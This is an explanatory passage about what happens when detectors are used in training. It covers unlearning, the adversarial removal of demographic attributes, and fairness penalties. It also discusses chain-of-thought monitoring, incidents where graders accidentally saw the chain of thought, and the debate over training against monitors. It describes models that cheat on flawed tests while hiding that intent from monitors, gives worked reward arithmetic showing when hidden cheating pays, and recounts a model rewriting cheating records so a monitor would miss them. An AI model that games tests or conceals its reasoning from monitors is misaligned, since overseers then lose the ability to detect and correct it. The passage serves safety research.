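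The hidden content here is in the reader's weights, and the retraining images only help to bring it out. The comparison also avoids some of the difficulty of finding an outside reader, because researchers can train the reference the same way as the original model, on the same retained data. But if unlearning has damaged the model's general abilities, the unlearned model may gain less from the images, and the gap will then underestimate the residue. The gap would also miss reconstruction, because if both models can deduce from the retained family facts that Wyatt is Camila's child, they will benefit equally from being asked to think it through.

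For fairness, direct evidence comes from another of Anwar and colleagues' loan experiments. They trained a model to summarise applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, while penalising any mention of nationality. The model and an outside reader both predicted the loan decision with 88% accuracy, and the summaries improved the outside reader's predictions about twice as much as the model's. Neither could tell an applicant's nationality from the summaries. There was no positive gap, although nationality had determined the tone and the tone helped determine the decision.

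Most proxies in a lender's files are probably open in the same way. Anyone with the right data can learn what a postcode reveals about race, so an auditor and the lender's model may extract the same amount from it. A gap of zero between them would show only that the postcode isn't a code that the model alone can read, and the lender could still be using it to redline.

The measure might be more useful when a lender buys numerical profiles of applicants from another company. Suppose the auditor trains a model to predict race from the profiles and it does poorly, while the company's own software, which is no more capable, does much better. This would suggest that the profiles contain information about race that the auditor's model can't yet decode. The auditor would still have to change the profiles and watch the loan decisions to find out whether the lender's model uses that information.

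## What happens when a detector is used in training

A developer with a good detector will be tempted to train with it. If a probe finds race in a model's activations, or a monitor finds plans to cheat in its chain of thought, the developer can subtract the detector's score from the model's reward. Let $R$ be the reward for doing the task, $D$ the strength of the detector's reaction and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Training then maximises

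$$R - \lambda D.$$

This rewards any change that lowers $D$. The model may lose the barred information, or the information may move somewhere the detector doesn't look.

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes some flawed tests. Cheating always passes them, while honest work passes 30% of the time. A monitor deducts 0.9 points whenever it finds a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. If the monitor always catches open cheating, the model earns 0.1 points by cheating openly and an average of 0.3 by working honestly. But if the model can cheat in a way that the monitor notices only one time in five, it earns an average of 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 points. Hidden cheating then earns the most points, and will until the developer repairs the tests.

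The developer also loses evidence about whether the model is cheating. Suppose the model cheats on 10% of tasks, and a CoT monitor that hasn't been used in training misses 10% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. When this monitor doesn't flag a task, the probability that the model cheated on it is about 1.1%. If the model learns to get 95% of its cheating past the monitor but cheats as often as before, that probability rises to 9.6%, which is almost the same as the 10% the developer would estimate without reading the CoT.

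### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this kind of training on tweets. An *encoder* turned each tweet into a list of numbers, which a classifier used for a simple task, such as predicting whether the tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji. The researchers balanced the data so that knowing the writer's race, gender or age would not help with the task, but the numbers still contained information about these attributes. A new classifier could predict race from the numbers produced for the emoji task with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

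Elazar and Goldberg then trained the encoder against an *adversary*, a second classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's numbers, much as Zhao and Gordon did with census data. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which is chance level, and stayed there. But for an encoder whose adversary scored 49.0%, a new classifier of the same design, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%.

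| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, more than four fifths of the advantage over guessing remained. This is probably because the adversary trained against an encoder that kept changing to defeat it, while the fresh classifier trained on a finished one. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

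How much information remains is disputed. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, 2019) repeated the experiments on mentions and found that the fresh classifier did poorly on new tweets from the same source and on other kinds of text. Some of what it had learned was therefore specific to the sample, and a lender might not be able to use it on new applicants. The adversary's score was still a poor guide, because it could not distinguish an encoder that had lost the attribute from one that still held it but had learned to evade the adversary.

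### Equal outcomes that depend on the group

Instead of penalising the presence of an attribute, a developer can penalise unequal outcomes. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained networks to label photographs of faces, for example as smiling or attractive, with the added penalty

$$\lambda\,(\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0)^2,$$

where $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_0$ are the average scores the network gives to two groups. This penalty puts no limit on what the network can represent about group membership.

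They tried 72 combinations of a target and a protected attribute, each with twelve values of the penalty weight $\lambda$, and trained a linear probe to read the protected attribute from the network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 combinations, the probe tended to do better as the penalty grew, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When the network had to predict who had been labelled attractive and treat men and women equally, the probe's accuracy for gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

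This happens because a network can equalise outcomes with less loss of accuracy if it can tell the groups apart. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men are labelled attractive, and the network must choose 50% of each. It loses the least accuracy by dropping the women who barely qualified and adding the men who narrowly missed. This requires a stricter threshold for women, which the network can apply only if it can tell women from men. Lipton and colleagues had proved that the most accurate classifier under such a constraint uses a separate threshold for each group.

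To show that the penalised networks work roughly this way, Lohaus and colleagues built one that does so openly. It has one output $f$ for the task and another, $g$, that predicts the group, and combines them as

$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1 g(x) + a_2.$$

Both outputs are weighted sums of the same features, so the researchers could merge them into one. The merged network has the same architecture as an ordinary network and no visible group predictor. On some tasks, its decisions closely matched those of the penalised network. The comparison also let the researchers identify people whom the penalised network rejected but would have accepted if they had appeared to belong to the other group.

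They argue that this is disparate treatment and likely unlawful in many American settings. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. They do not expect the same result from methods, such as Elazar and Goldberg's, that train a network's features to hide the attribute, although the network's earlier layers might still encode it.

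### Defences against recovery

Most unlearning methods train against a detector from the start, because they reward the model for failing to produce the forget set. The relearning experiments showed how much knowledge can survive this training.

A developer can also train a model to resist recovery by making attempts to restore the knowledge part of the unlearning process. The model becomes resistant to the attempts used in training, which may differ from later ones. Circuit breaking and the tamper-resistant method that Siddiqui and colleagues tried have both done poorly on new tests. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted recovery for much longer. Nobody had optimised those models against a recovery test, so a test's failure to recover the knowledge is also better evidence that the knowledge is absent.

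### Penalising the chain of thought

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a reasoning model when its chain of thought (CoT) revealed cheating. Under enough pressure, the model learned to hide its intent and continued to cheat. They recommended training only with monitors that see the model's output and not its CoT.

That separation helps, but it leaks. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which penalties on the output can change the CoT:

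- A model that learns to write safe-looking replies may generalise and write safe-looking CoTs too.
- The reply comes after the CoT, so a safe-looking CoT can make a safe-looking reply more likely. When the reply earns a reward, training reinforces everything that led to it, including the CoT.

The paper introduces a remedy for each. An earlier research note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, found that models stopped mentioning a penalised property in their CoTs even when it was relevant to the task. One reader suggested giving the CoT and the reply separate vocabularies, so that habits would transfer less easily between them.

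The barred information can also move into how a text presents its facts, as it did in Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries. *Optimization around Control*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a similar example. One summary compares the loan with the applicant's income, another compares it with their *disposable* income, and the decision at the next step differs as a result.

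### Three relations between rewards

Penalties on the CoT do not always hide reasoning. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, offer Google DeepMind's explanation. They divide the reward into an *output reward*, which depends only on the final output, and a *CoT reward*, which depends only on the text of the CoT. The CoT reward acts on what the model writes, while the output reward acts on the computation the model needs to get the right result. There are three cases:

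- The rewards are *in conflict* if text that earns a high CoT reward can't describe the computation that earns a high output reward. The coding model with flawed tests is an example, because cheating pays but describing it costs points.
- They are *orthogonal* if some text can do both. A model that gets a reward for writing only in capitals can still announce, in capitals, that it is going to cheat.
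- They are *aligned* if writing text that earns the CoT reward makes the model do computation that improves its output. Rewarding sound steps in a derivation can have this effect.

The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks: inserting backdoors into code and keeping track of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. A conflict can arise even when the developer doesn't forbid any subject. On the coin task, a penalty for long CoTs was enough, because the model resorted to abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

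Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments that applied pressure to CoTs found no concealment. The framework assumes that the CoT is transparent before this training, and mainly concerns tasks where the important computation happens in the CoT.

Conflict matches the incentive condition for proxies quite closely, because the barred content still improves the result but the model can no longer express it openly. Whether the model learns to conceal that content also depends on its means of doing so, either permitted wordings or the ability to compute without writing. Training under conflict was difficult, which suggests that the models tested had little of either. A model like GPT-6 Astra, which has more of both, might learn to conceal sooner under the same penalty, but the experiments did not test this.

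The fairness results fit the same conditions. Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data gave the encoder no incentive to keep information about race, but it still kept some. When they unbalanced the data so that race helped with the emoji task, a fresh classifier's accuracy at predicting race from an encoder trained without an adversary rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. The networks that Lohaus and colleagues studied had the means to infer gender, because a photograph usually reveals it, and an incentive to do so, because training penalized unequal outcomes.

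Removing the incentive for a behaviour is therefore safer than penalising its visible signs. After early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise unwanted actions, such as taking permissions the model was not given. These tasks do not reward finishing the job, so the model gets no reward for taking the same action more covertly.

### Accidental grading

Two companies have accidentally run this experiment on large models. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

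Anthropic did not know how much this had changed the models' reasoning. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long CoTs, the success rate had risen from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. The error might have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable.

Anthropic revised its figures in August. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new estimates of the share of episodes that exposed a CoT and went into training: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7 and less than 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and 4.8. All are lower bounds, because Anthropic had several times found more leaks after thinking it had found nearly all of them. According to Mowshowitz, the company now believes the exposure substantially damaged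 Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it sees no evidence that the CoTs have become less faithful. Webull reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

The safety organisation Redwood Research was more troubled by the repetition than by the harm to these models. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the error. If 8% of inputs contain a CoT, the chance that a sample of 100 has none is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood also suggests an automatic check that changes the CoT, keeps the rest of the episode fixed and tests whether the reward changes. Auditors apply the same paired test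 to loan applications.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Redwood authors, suspects these errors are not the main source of pressure on Claude's CoTs. He thinks the models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their replies, so training on replies shapes both.

OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in spring 2026, after building a system to search its past training runs. Some of the language models that grade training attempts had been able to read the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

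OpenAI looked for damage and found no clear sign of it. Showing graders the CoT had no easily measured effect on the grades, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. In separate experiments, it deliberately applied pressure to CoTs, nearly always on more samples than in any affected release, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

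Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident had raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements that an overall score would miss. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only then, this would happen in about 15 of every million attempts overall. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%.

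Very weak pressure can also add up over a long training run. As a rough approximation, if a grader's seeing the CoT shifts the grades by a fraction $s$ of their normal variation, then $N$ affected samples have the same effect as $sN$ samples graded entirely on the CoT. The reviewer gives the hypothetical example of a ten-trillion-token run in which 1.5% of tokens are affected and $s$ is 1%. This would be equivalent to 1.5 billion tokens of direct training on the CoT, plausibly more than in almost any published study of how such training harms monitorability.

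OpenAI's findings are moderately good evidence that accidentally exposing a small amount of chain of thought to graders doesn't always do visible harm. They don't establish what percentage of episodes can safely be exposed, because the same percentage could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the graders reacted to the chain of thought and whether their reactions conflicted with the rest of the reward.

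### Whether to train against monitors

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the method they use to detect a model's misbehavior. This training teaches the model to defeat the method, so developers lose the method when they most need it. The argument resembles the rule that a test set must stay out of the training data.

Anthropic says it follows a version of this rule. It does not train directly against its training monitors, audits or deployment monitors. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that reproduces it, develop a fix using that test, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. The separation is incomplete because what the monitors find still influences what Anthropic changes. If one in ten candidate fixes solves a problem and another one in ten only hides it, half of the fixes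 that pass the monitor leave the problem in place. Direct training would be worse because it would optimize the model to pass the monitor.

An Anthropic stress test gives some idea of how much feedback helps such a search. Staff had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating to make them harder for the training monitor to detect. A single attempt lowered detection rates, but the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough for it to count as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts over ten rounds and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the kinds of cheating below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard on the monitor because the company does not train models against it. The result is a good reason to continue that policy.

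Some alignment researchers think an absolute ban on using detectors in training goes too far. Nearly all training for good behaviour already relies on imperfect signals, such as ratings by people or models of whether a reply looks good. These raters can be fooled too, yet training on their ratings has produced models that are mostly helpful and honest. If developers never train on anything close to a model's reasoning, they may also fail to make that reasoning trustworthy when mistakes would be serious. These researchers would train with several strong and varied detectors, so that behaving well is easier than fooling them all, and keep others for evaluation.

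How well this works depends on whether the detectors fail independently. Four independent detectors that each miss 20% of hidden cheating would together miss only 0.16%. If the same wording fools all four, they still miss 20%, and training will tend to produce that wording. A fifth detector kept for evaluation might well share the weakness. Opponents also worry that a developer who trains on CoTs for everyday reasons, such as making them tidier or the product safer, may remove the only readable evidence of a deliberate plan to deceive.

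The case for training against a detector is strongest when the developer can check the result another way. For example, a developer who trains against a detector of cheating on programming tests can inspect the programs afterwards. A hidden aim may leave no such trace until the model acts on it, so a detector of hidden aims is more useful if developers keep it out of training.

Keeping the CoT entirely out of training is also difficult. Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from older ones. Anthropic notes that some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.
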